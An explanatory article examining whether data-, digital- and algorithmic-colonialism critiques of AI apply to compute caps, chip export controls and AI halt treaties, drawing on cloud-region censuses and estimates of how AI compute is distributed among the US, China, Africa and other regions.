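# Colonialism critiques of AI applied to compute limits, chip export controls and halt treaties

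## What compute limits are and who holds the compute

Compute limits are rules that restrict how much computing power developers may use to build artificial intelligence, or that restrict the sale of the specialised chips they need. Supporters usually justify these limits on grounds of safety or national security. Many scholars and activists describe the AI industry as a new form of colonialism because it takes data, labour and minerals from poorer countries and imposes finished systems on them. If they are right, it matters whether a limit on AI would restrain that industry or lock in the advantage of the rich countries that already own most of the hardware.

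### Compute, and why chips are a point of control

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Training, when a model learns from a very large body of data, needs more compute than any other part of development.

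Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a run of 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. On the same hardware, cost grows roughly in proportion to FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost hundreds of millions. The usual unit for stocks of chips is the "H100-equivalent", named after a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2023.

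"Compute governance" means steering AI by tracking, allocating or restricting chips and their use. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make this practical. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or a trained model can copy it again. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and calculate how many operations they can perform. Their supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia leads in design, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

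A critic of colonialism is likely to start with the fourth property. Chip controls work because everyone else's supply must pass through a few firms under a few governments, and those governments are best placed to write the controls. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposal, and they suggest guardrails such as exempting small-scale computing and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology.

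### Three instruments and whom they bind

A training threshold attaches duties, such as reporting or safety testing, to any training run above a set number of FLOP. A compute cap is stricter because it forbids runs above a set size, or forbids a country or company to hold more than a set number of chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss building a cap into the hardware by physically limiting the links between chips, so that nobody could join enough of them for a very large run. A threshold or cap formally treats a laboratory in California and one in Nairobi alike, but few organisations can pay for a run big enough to reach it. The burden therefore falls first on the leading organisations and would reach others only as they caught up.

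Under an export control, a state requires a licence to ship certain goods to certain countries, and it can refuse the licence. The legal duty falls on the exporter, but buyers in the listed countries go without, while buyers elsewhere can order as many chips as they can afford. US restrictions on sales to China are the main example. When Nvidia designed two weaker chips to comply with them, the US soon extended the restrictions to both. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have put chip quotas on much of the rest of the world.

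A halt is an agreed or imposed stop to the development of more capable AI until stated conditions are met. It binds every developer but affects the leading ones first, because they are closest to building more capable systems. None of the draft treaties for a halt is in force. Most of them are aimed at superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks).

An objection to one of these instruments may not apply to the others. A state that imposes an export control keeps building AI while its target struggles to. A halt stops both, but the leading country keeps the models and chips it already has unless the terms require it to give them up. A halt's effect on each country therefore depends a good deal on which one leads and by how much.

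### The 2023 census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first attempt to map rented AI compute in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Their unit was the cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area whose computers outside customers can rent. They checked the websites and customer interfaces of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent), all large, as they stood in October 2023. They recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2023, or the two reduced-performance models made for China. They then interviewed ten people from research, policy and the cloud companies to help explain the pattern.

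They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of these chips. They sorted countries by the best chip on offer. An A100 or H100 is good enough for training, while a V100 is slow for training but adequate for inference, which means running an already trained model.

| Category | Best chip for rent, October 2023 | How many | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
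| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17, counting the US and China | United States, China, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Compute Desert | None | Everyone else, by subtraction about 165 of the UN's 193 members | Nearly all of Africa, but also Belgium, Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates |

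The names play on "Global North" and "Global South", loose labels for the richer, historically dominant countries and the poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. The two divisions matched closely. Setting aside the US and China, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found only one Global South country in the top tier, India, and only one Global North country in the second, Switzerland. H100s, the most powerful chips, could be rented in only nine regions worldwide, eight in the US and one in the Netherlands. China had more regions with AI chips than the US (27 against 22), but mostly with V100s.

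Export controls explain the Chinese result, but not why Brazil or South Africa had only old chips, since neither was a target. The interviewees pointed to path dependence: the first big cluster of companies training large models grew up in the US, cloud providers put their best machines there, and developers elsewhere could send their training jobs over the network with little loss of performance. Older chips spread more widely because applications such as voice assistants respond badly when the server is an ocean away. This supports the colonial critique only in part, because the inequality is real and follows a familiar geographic pattern, but most of it arose without any limit on compute.

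A count of cloud regions is also incomplete. It records whether a region offers a chip but not how many, which providers keep secret (the interviewees thought the true numbers would show a larger American lead). It excludes custom designs such as Google's own AI chips, and the private clusters that companies such as Meta run for themselves. It also excludes government supercomputers, so Finland falls in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public machine with 11,912 AI-capable chips. Including supercomputers would still leave the poorer countries behind. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, and found that four countries held 74% of the listed capacity in 2023. Most of those machines, even the newer ones, were built for purposes that predate the AI boom and are poorly suited to training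 models.

### What a state gains by hosting compute

A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil, fine the operator, demand records or cut the power, and no other state has an equal claim to do so. A law aimed at servers in another country is much harder to enforce, and that country may contest it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore argue that the location of data centres affects who can make rules for AI. A Compute North state could require an audit of the data and algorithms before a training run begins on its territory, and so shape which systems reach the world market. A Compute South state could decide which finished systems run locally, but would have little say over how they are built. A country in the Compute Desert can do neither through local data centres. If it is poor, it depends on services that foreigners develop and run under foreign law. If it is rich, it has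 other means of influence, such as diplomatic pull or the money to build a public computing facility.

Hosting compute matters most to states that have no other way to influence AI developers. The US has legal authority over the leading developers because they are American companies, and the European Union can set conditions for entry to a market that developers want. Most countries in the Global South have neither source of influence.

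Still, a government has less control over a data centre on its territory than it may appear to when a foreign company owns it. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American police obtain warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) break the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country's companies occupy and which ones take place on its soil. Switzerland has nine elements through its companies and one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov write that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself.

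The census team of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu has since made a similar distinction in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), which separates three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. Only the US, China and a handful of European countries have both data centres and a domestic provider in the study to run them. Any cap or halt that relied on inspecting data centres would depend on much the same few governments to inspect them.

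### Newer figures for the United States, China and Africa

The 2023 census is out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that pace has held, there is now over thirty times as much as at the time of the census.

The number of cloud regions has grown more slowly. The newer paper by Hawkins and colleagues covers nine providers, including three European firms added since the first census. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the totals at 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. The US has 26 of those 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Twenty-four countries have chips suitable for training. The first census counted 17, but the two figures are hard to compare because the newer paper covers more providers. South Africa is the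 only African country listed, and Brazil is the only South American one. The first census had also found old V100 chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru.

The US has far more AI compute than China, although by that measure they look nearly equal. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself. The American share is rising, and was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service. According to the same report, China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of computing power is much lower because it relies on weaker chips, partly due to export controls.

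Compute is more unevenly distributed by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud firms, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

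The Chinese figures may be too low. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's list of large AI clusters, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because coverage is thin and China discloses little. But only an enormous undercount would close the gap. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, found three Chinese sites among the roughly sixty largest in operation or under construction in July 2026.

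Electrical capacity is a third measure, and the only one here that covers future plans. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data centres worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the US. Companies' announced plans would bring the total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73% in the US and 93% in the ten largest national markets. The study's 2030 figure for China is only 2.5 gigawatts, which probably reflects what Chinese companies announce more than what they will build.

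Africa's share of the world's compute is small on every measure, though estimates differ. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* cites the most direct estimate, by Guy Zibi of the consultancy Xalam Analytics, that roughly 0.2% of global AI compute is in Africa. The continent's share of all data-centre capacity, most of which has nothing to do with AI, is somewhat higher. ITWeb, citing an industry association's 2026 report, puts it at 360 megawatts, or 0.6% of the world's capacity, for a continent with about a fifth of the world's people. Zibi's figure is 500 to 600 megawatts, according to Okonji (2026), in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*. Chip counts are rare, but CIO Africa's *Inside Africa's push to bring the AI era home* records a first delivery of about 3,000 Nvidia chips to South Africa,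 under a deal with the African technology company Cassava. By comparison, the sixty-odd giant sites in Liang's article total about 12 million H100-equivalents.

Growth alone will not close this gap. TechAfrica News (2026) reports a forecast that African data-centre capacity will triple by 2030 while the world's quadruples, leaving Africa's share flat or slightly lower. Cheap electricity seems unlikely to change that. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in computing services among 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at a world price, so the cost of producing compute differs between countries by only 12 to 20%. Slightly more expensive finance, or slightly less trust from foreign customers, can cancel the advantage of cheap power. Lokshin concludes that the main thing poorer countries lack is credibility with buyers,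 which includes enforceable data rules, dependable power contracts and good relations with the buyers' governments.

### Where North and South stop being useful

Most writing on AI and colonialism divides the world into Global North and Global South. The figures support this division for most countries, but three cases do not fit it well.

China is the hardest case to classify. It usually counts as part of the Global South, and it is the chief target of American chip controls. But it also holds the second-largest share of the world's compute, has its own chip industry and cloud companies, and hosts more AI-equipped cloud regions than any country except the US. Export controls on China therefore restrict a rival power with a real prospect of making its own chips, while the same controls on Kenya or Bolivia would restrict countries that have almost no compute or chip industry of their own.

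India is a former colony and poor on average. In 2023 it was also the only Global South country besides China where customers could rent training-grade chips. The Indian conglomerate Reliance plans a one-gigawatt site in Gujarat, according to Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters. The site would have more capacity than all of Africa's data centres have now.

The Gulf states are rich but had very little AI compute until recently. In 2023, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar were in the Compute Desert, and Saudi Arabia offered only V100s. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list included a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a 1.5-gigawatt one at Neom in Saudi Arabia. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and operate it with several American firms. The campus would make the Emirates one of the largest hosts of compute in the world, but its chips need US permission for export, and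 the US government can revise the terms.

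## Data colonialism, digital colonialism, algorithmic colonization and decolonial AI

Cloud companies put their best chips near their largest customers, so an uneven distribution of compute does not by itself prove colonialism. A critic who calls it colonial has to explain who is colonising whom, and how. Writers on technology use the word freely. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, an essay by the historian Quinn Slobodian, lists five books since 2022 with "empire" or "empires" in the title. Slobodian thinks the vocabulary works better as a rallying cry than as analysis, but he reports that two academic articles behind much of it, one on "data colonialism" and one on "digital colonialism", have more than 2,000 and 1,000 citations respectively. Two further papers, both from 2020, add "algorithmic colonization" and "decolonial AI". The four accounts disagree about what makes a practice colonial.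 A limit on compute could itself be a colonial act under some of them, but it is hard to see how it could be under others.

### Colonialism and coloniality

Maldonado-Torres, in *On the Coloniality of Being*, defines colonialism as a political and economic relation in which a people's sovereignty rests on the power of another nation. By that definition, most colonialism has ended. Most of the Americas threw off European rule first, and most of Asia and Africa followed after the Second World War.

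"Coloniality" is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's name for the racial hierarchy and division of labour that outlasted colonial rule. He introduced the idea in a 1992 Spanish essay, which a magazine reposted in English as *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2017). European colonisers had sorted conquered peoples into races and divided up the world's work along the same lines. Quijano observed that, long after independence, most of the world's exploited people still belonged to the groups the colonisers had classified as inferior. In *Questioning "Race"*, he calls this pattern deeper and longer-lasting than the colonialism that produced it.

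Quijano also explains how the pattern could survive without foreign governors. The colonisers first suppressed local ways of producing knowledge, keeping only what was useful to them in mining, farming and engineering. They withheld their own methods at first, then taught them partially and selectively to draw some of the colonised into their institutions. European culture became attractive because it gave access to power, so open repression was no longer necessary. A critic of chip controls could draw on much of this, since a licensing system also lets a leading country decide which parts of a valuable technology others may have. Quijano was writing about culture and knowledge, though, so the application to chips is a reconstruction rather than his own argument.

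Maldonado-Torres restricts "coloniality" to the legacy of a history that began with the conquest of the Americas, when ranking by race became tied to a new system of labour (including slavery and serfdom) organised around a world market. Writers on AI often drop this restriction. Under it, anyone who calls an AI practice an instance of coloniality has to trace the practice back to that history, and showing that a strong company dominates a weak country isn't enough. Calling the practice colonial by analogy is much easier because it requires only a resemblance.

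### Couldry and Mejias on human life as raw material

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out the thesis of data colonialism in an article, *Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018), and then in a book, *The Costs of Connection* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019). In the book, they argue that companies now appropriate human life as historical colonisers appropriated territory, by extracting data from people's everyday use of apps and other connected devices. A podcast summary from the Berkman Klein Center (2024) gives their more recent definition of data colonialism as an emerging social order for appropriating human life through digital data.

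Other critics had already attacked the data economy, most famously Shoshana Zuboff, who called it "surveillance capitalism". Couldry and Mejias (2022) agree with them that companies continuously extract economic value from people's lives, but place this practice within the centuries-old relation between colonialism and capitalism. They argue that the appropriation of data is building a new social and economic order from which capitalism will profit.

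Couldry and Mejias compare clicking "accept" under pages of unreadable terms and conditions to the *Requerimiento*, a demand that Spanish conquerors read out to indigenous communities who could not understand it. The communities had to accept the rule of the Crown and the Church or face dispossession and enslavement. In both cases, the consent is a fiction. The penalties for refusal are not comparable, but the data colonialism thesis does not need them to be, because it concerns what the companies take more than how they get it.

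On this account, the victims of data colonialism include people in rich countries. Anyone with a phone produces data, so a commuter in London is subject to data colonialism as much as one in Lagos, even if Couldry and Mejias expect the effects to follow old colonial divisions. This makes the thesis hard to use against compute limits. A rule that favours American AI developers over Kenyan ones may well be unfair, but developers in either country could be collecting the data, and the people whose data they collect gain nothing from a local collector unless it treats them better.

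Couldry and Mejias propose a correspondingly broad remedy of six tasks for "decolonising" data, including rethinking what data is for, restoring well-being, naming alternative worldviews and creating new kinds of social relations. These are aims more than policies, and a government could pursue all six with or without a compute limit on training runs.

### Kwet on owning software, hardware and networks

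Michael Kwet, a sociologist who wrote his doctorate on technology in South African schools, argues in *Digital colonialism* (2019) that US multinationals control the architecture of the digital world, meaning its software, hardware and network connectivity. In his account, this control leads to other forms of domination, and the companies use their monopoly power to extract wealth through rent and surveillance. His later essay, also titled *Digital colonialism*, defines the term more generally as one country's use of digital technology to dominate another country or territory politically, economically and socially. He calls software, hardware and network connectivity together the "means of computation", an echo of Marx's means of production.

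Software, hardware and networks each create dependence in a different way. With software, dependence is determined by who may inspect and change the code. Free and open-source licences once gave poorer countries programs that nobody could take away from them. Kwet argues that cloud computing undid much of this, because the program runs on a company's machines and users cannot alter it, whatever the licence permits. With hardware, he compares server farms, dominated by Amazon and Microsoft, to the heavy machinery of the colonial era. With networks, he points to undersea cables in which Google and Facebook own or lease strands, and to the many people in the Global South who have so little mobile data that Facebook is effectively their internet.

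A company with more data can build a better AI service, which attracts more users, who supply more data, and this feedback loop widens the gap. Kwet sees the same division of labour as under the old empires, with poor countries supplying raw material and cheap work and buying back the finished product. The workers he describes include cobalt miners in the Congo, data annotators in Africa and China, and content moderators in India who may earn as little as $3,500 a year.

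Kwet's main case study is South African schools. Microsoft supplies at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments, trains teachers to use its products, and has proposed collecting data on users from school into adulthood. Children who learn on one company's software are likely to stay with it, and some will become programmers who build for it. *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt* (Kwet 2022) extends the argument to physical investment. Foreign corporations build infrastructure to capture a market for the long term, so the host country takes on a debt in the form of later dependence. On this view, a new data centre in Johannesburg could deepen South Africa's dependence, even though it would improve the country's position in a census of cloud regions.

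Kwet has strong evidence of American dominance. He cites work by the economist Sean Starrs in which US companies take 76% of the profits of the world's largest firms in software and IT services, against 10% for Chinese companies. The more recent figures on who owns the world's AI chips also show American dominance. His case that this dominance amounts to domination is weaker, because a company can gain a large market share by selling a good product. To show domination, Kwet needs cases in which a country tried to stop relying on American technology and could not, or suffered heavily for trying. He has some, such as Microsoft's efforts to stop African governments from adopting the free operating system Linux in ministries and schools, but too few to support the claim.

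Kwet proposes common ownership as the remedy, with rich countries sharing knowledge and transferring technology, and a socialist "Digital Tech Deal" replacing corporate control. Of the four accounts, his comes closest to the dispute over compute. He complains that rich countries and their corporations protect their advantage when they should be sharing the building blocks of prosperity. A ban on selling chips to a poor country would fit that complaint almost exactly, but a rule that stopped American companies from building larger systems would fit much less well, because those companies already own the means of computation.

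### Birhane on imported AI in Africa

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Abeba Birhane argues that AI developed by Western companies and imported by Africans serves African needs badly, stunts local products, and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. She wrote the paper after a technology conference in Morocco where, she recalls, speakers promised that AI would lift Africa out of poverty and hardly anyone mentioned its harms.

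Birhane's clearest example is a population density map of most of Africa, which Facebook announced in 2016 that it was making from satellite images, population data and computer vision (software that recognises objects in pictures). Facebook presented the project as humanitarian. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about where Africans live. She borrows Zuboff's idea of "conquest by declaration", in which a power announces a claim, acts as though it were valid, and waits for everyone else to adjust. She questions Facebook's standing to make the map, not the map's accuracy, and an accurate map could still be useful to a health ministry.

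Lending apps assess a phone user's credit risk by recording their browsing history, likes and locations. Two of the most prominent in Kenya, Branch and Tala, operate from California. Birhane argues that such lenders profit by keeping poor borrowers in debt and damage older local lending arrangements built on shared norms. She also cites the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, whose 2019 profit of $620 million went into dividends. The British firm Vodafone controlled 40% of the shares, and mainly wealthy foreign investors held another 25%. But the Kenyan government held the remaining 35%, so a substantial part of the money went to the Kenyan state.

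Birhane supports her claim that imports stunt local products with the example of Nigeria. She reports that the country imports 90% of the software it uses and that local programmers mostly write add-ons for foreign packages. The 90% figure is weak evidence because it comes from a web page, which she consulted in 2019, by a group called Knowledge Commons Brasil, and it covers software in general, not AI. A country would also be likely to import most of its software if its domestic industry had never got started for other reasons, such as a shortage of finance. The detail about add-ons is better evidence because it describes local skill going into extending foreign products, but showing that imports were the cause would require a comparison over time or with a country that restricted them.

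Birhane's argument about poor fit has more support, though the best example is from medicine. Routine mammograms save lives in rich countries. A study she cites found that self-examination and clinical examination work better in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. An AI system could therefore read mammograms very well and still be the wrong purchase there.

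Birhane writes that governments drove traditional colonialism, whereas corporations drive algorithmic colonialism for profit. She adds that the two depend on each other and that the line between them is fuzzy. Because export controls and halt treaties are acts of governments, anyone who wants to use her account against them also needs to show, for example, that corporations wrote the rules or stand to gain from them.

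She also denies that she is rejecting AI, or even AI from the West, and instead criticizes the business model of the big technology monopolies. She praises a system for spotting disease in cassava plants, built by a Kenyan researcher and her team, and in an interview for ETC Group's *Algorithmic Colonisation with Abeba Birhane* (2020) she said that whether AI does good or harm depends on its objective. An African team working on crops would lose something under a limit strict enough to apply to it. But Birhane is just as critical of the attitude that data and AI are all that Africa lacks, so on her view a country loses nothing by going without an imported system it did not need.

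### Five sites of algorithmic coloniality

*Decolonial AI* (2020) came partly from inside the industry. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and their co-author Marie-Therese Png was at Oxford. They use Quijano's concept directly in their term "algorithmic coloniality", which covers algorithms' effects on the allocation of resources, political behaviour and existing systems of discrimination, where these continue colonial patterns. They divide the world into metropoles, which are centres of power, and peripheries, which have less power and contest the centre's authority. A metropole may be a government or a company. They warn that this model can reduce reality to "the West and the rest".

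They divide algorithmic coloniality into oppression, exploitation and dispossession, and illustrate these with five "sites".

*Algorithmic decision systems* are the site of oppression, in which automated systems extend one group's unjust subordination by another. Mohamed and colleagues give Kenya's biometric identity scheme as an example, and Birhane explains how it could have this effect. To enrol, people needed documents such as a birth certificate, which some ethnic and religious minorities had long struggled to obtain. This seemingly neutral requirement would therefore have shut out people whom the state had already neglected. Such oppression does not require a foreign power, since Mohamed and colleagues also include American policing and New Zealand's use of predictive models on Māori families, where a state acts on its own population.

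*Ghost workers* are the people who label the images and text from which AI systems learn, often for very low pay and in countries with limited labour law. The industry exploits these workers, though Mohamed and colleagues concede that the work also brings income and flexibility. They argue that the exploitation has a colonial element because companies can move the work to wherever labour is cheapest, and colonial history helps explain why it is cheap there.

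"Decolonial AI" also counts *beta-testing* as exploitation when a company tries out an unfinished system abroad because the law at home would forbid it or because the other country has fewer safeguards. The paper's main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, which it reports developed its methods in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017 to use them later in Britain and the US. Of the two, only the Nigerian election came before the Brexit referendum and US presidential election of 2016, which made the firm notorious. The order does not affect the charge that the firm chose places with weak data protection.

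Mohamed and colleagues list *national policies and AI governance* under dispossession. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented in the debate. They also point to the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because it did not reflect their interests.

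Mohamed and colleagues' other site of dispossession is *international social development*, including projects promoted under labels such as "AI for Good". They name "surveillance humanitarianism" as one form that such help can take. Donors and companies arrive with a technical solution before anyone has asked the community what it wants. Facebook's population map would be a natural example. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that developers design such systems with the people who will live with them.

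### Dispossession by regulation

Of the five sites, AI governance is the most relevant to compute limits. Mohamed and colleagues define algorithmic dispossession as a process in which certain regulatory policies centralise power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive a disempowered majority of them. They took the idea from earlier work on capitalism and data, including the geographer David Harvey's. In their account regulation can itself be a means of dispossession, whereas Birhane looks for colonial behaviour mainly in what companies sell, and Kwet in what they own.

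The definition also doesn't depend on motive, so a committee that writes a standard in good faith can still dispossess people if the standard concentrates power. Mohamed and colleagues worry especially about the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because first movers may gain an advantage as other governments adopt rules that don't suit their own countries. They apply similar scrutiny to the Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines from 2017 that dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. They accept that both problems are critical, but object that the guidelines overlooked the fact that conflict zones in developing countries face such risks first, and failed to consider whose values the rules represented.

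So by 2020, critics had the published concepts they needed to attack compute limits as colonial. A cap or an export control is a regulatory policy that a few governments are in a position to write, and a few companies already own most of the hardware. Applying the definition to these facts, a critic can conclude that the limit dispossesses everyone else. Mohamed and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Their governance examples concern data flows and ethical principles, and none restricts hardware.

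The argument would still have to satisfy both halves of the definition. A rule that few countries wrote, or that keeps the same countries in the lead, must also deprive the majority of some power, asset or right. An export control clearly does this to a buyer who had the money for chips and now cannot get them. If a cap is so high that only a handful of companies could ever reach it, the critic has to argue that other countries lose a real future possibility.

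### Three tactics for a decolonial AI

Mohamed and colleagues call their proposals "tactics" because they do not think there is a final solution. The first is a *critical technical practice*, an idea from the computer scientist Philip Agre. Researchers would examine their own assumptions while building systems, instead of leaving that to an ethics review at the end. For example, fairness researchers would ask whom a mathematical definition of fairness protects, and AI safety researchers, who try to make systems act in line with human values, would ask whose values those are.

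*Reverse tutelage* means the centre learns from the periphery. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Affected users exposed its limitations, and the developers documented improvements in later releases. The remaining tactic is to renew *political communities* that can shape, contest and reverse the use of AI. The paper's models are grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African network of machine learning researchers.

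These tactics change who builds AI and how, and they are fairly modest compared with the diagnosis. A community that can reverse the use of a system could presumably also refuse it, which leaves some room for prohibition. But Mohamed and colleagues look forward to a wave of AI-driven breakthroughs and do not suggest that anyone should stop building AI.

| Critique | Who colonises | What they take or control | Who suffers | Remedy |
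|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data colonialism (Couldry and Mejias) | Companies that collect data | Human life, recorded as data | Anyone who produces data, in rich and poor countries | New purposes for data and new social relations |
| Digital colonialism (Kwet) | US technology corporations, with support from the US state | Software, hardware and networks | Countries of the Global South | Common ownership, free software, technology transfer |
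| Algorithmic colonization (Birhane) | Western technology monopolies | Digital infrastructure, and authority over what counts as a problem or as knowledge | African users, especially poor people and minorities, and local developers | Critical scrutiny of imports, local AI for local needs |
| Algorithmic coloniality (Mohamed and colleagues) | Metropoles, whether governments or companies | Labour, test populations, power to make rules | Peripheries, including minorities inside rich countries | Critical technical practice, reverse tutelage, political communities |

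### A hard case: Chinese facial recognition in Harare

Birhane lists Harare, the capital of Zimbabwe, among African cities that were introducing facial recognition, citing a 2018 news report that the Zimbabwean government was getting the technology from China. Zimbabwe is a former British colony, the supplier is not Western, and the buyer is an African state that wants to watch its own citizens. The purchase is not colonialism in the strict sense, because Zimbabwe is sovereign and its government chose the system.

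For Couldry and Mejias, data colonialism depends on whether somebody turns the faces of Harare's residents into a continuing source of economic value, not on the supplier's nationality. If the supplier keeps the images and uses them to improve a product it sells elsewhere, the case fits their concept well. If the images stay on a police server in Harare, the system is surveillance, and may be brutal, but the supplier has appropriated little.

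Kwet's general definition isn't limited to any nationality either, although his thesis is about an American empire. He acknowledges that the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua have large market shares abroad but still calls the US the supreme technological power. Under his definition, the system would be colonial if China or a Chinese company could use it to dominate Zimbabwe, for instance by viewing the footage or threatening to withdraw support. The definition does not cover Zimbabwe's own police dominating Zimbabweans.

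Birhane's account partly fits this case. She writes about Western monopolies, while here a government is buying the software, more for security than for profit. Her practical objections still apply, because the software may work badly on faces unlike those in its training data, and the city acquires the means for a surveillance state. But in the ETC Group interview she said that even an Ethiopian system trained on Ethiopian faces would fail to pick out suspicious people, because suspiciousness is not visible in a face. If so, local ownership would not fix the problem, and her strongest objection has little to do with where the system came from.

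The case fits the account by Mohamed and colleagues most easily. The system could be oppressive if the police use it against groups that are already marginal, and exploitative if the supplier chose Harare as a testing ground because it had few safeguards. But China did not inherit the European empires, so a Chinese sale does not obviously continue the pattern that Quijano described. Colonial rule may have left Zimbabwe dependent on foreign technology, whoever sells it, but if that dependence makes the sale colonial, almost any advanced import by a former colony would count as coloniality, and the term would no longer distinguish harmful purchases from useful ones.

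If American chip controls made Chinese suppliers less competitive, Zimbabwe's government might escape its dependence on them, but it would also have fewer sellers to choose from, and a larger share of those would be American.

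## How the critique was extended from data to compute

Critics describe both having too much foreign AI and having too little as colonial. In Harare, for example, residents might complain that a foreign system watches them, and programmers might complain that they cannot get good chips.

Four complaints recur in this literature, often in the same paragraph. *Extraction* is taking data, labour or minerals from a country and giving little back. *Imposition* is introducing systems that the people living with them did not ask for, or that fit their circumstances badly. *Exclusion* is withholding something a country needs, such as chips. *Lack of voice* is a country having to live under rules it had no part in writing.

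A policy can address one of these complaints and cause another. If the US refused to license chips for any buyer in Zimbabwe, it would be harder for the police to run facial recognition, but also harder for a university to train a model in Shona. If every state had a vote on a worldwide compute cap, poorer states would have a say, but the cap could still leave them with almost no compute.

### From raw material to the machines that process it

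The argument that leads from data to chips goes roughly like this:

1. Companies in rich countries take data from poorer ones.
2. Data is worth little until someone trains a model on it, so most of the value goes to whoever has the chips.
3. Poorer countries have few chips, so they go on supplying data and buying finished systems.
4. Rich countries have a duty to help them get chips.
5. A rich country that blocks the sale of chips therefore keeps poorer countries in a colonial position.

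This reconstruction combines parts of the argument from several authors. Couldry and Mejias argued that companies take data, but said little about hardware. Colonial trade suggests a way to extend the argument to hardware. A colony that exported cotton and imported cloth lost out because cotton was cheap and because the colony had no mills. Kwet made this kind of comparison when he likened server farms to the heavy machinery of the colonial era.

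*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) makes the ownership of machines part of a wider argument about AI governance. Png, who had co-written "Decolonial AI" two years earlier, writes that the debate led by Northern institutions covers bias, transparency, autonomous weapons and "runaway AI", while Southern scholars and activists also discuss trade, patents, mining, labour and infrastructure. She argues that countries in the South need to produce and own technological infrastructure to benefit from AI research.

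Her best example concerns the points where local internet providers connect to Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. She cites the researchers Rosa and Hauge, who found that most of these points are in the Global North and that more than twice as many Southern countries as Northern ones have none. A provider in a country without one pays more to reach the companies' content, while the data that earns the companies money still flows north. The missing equipment causes both exclusion and extraction, which may be one reason writers so often treat the two as the same problem.

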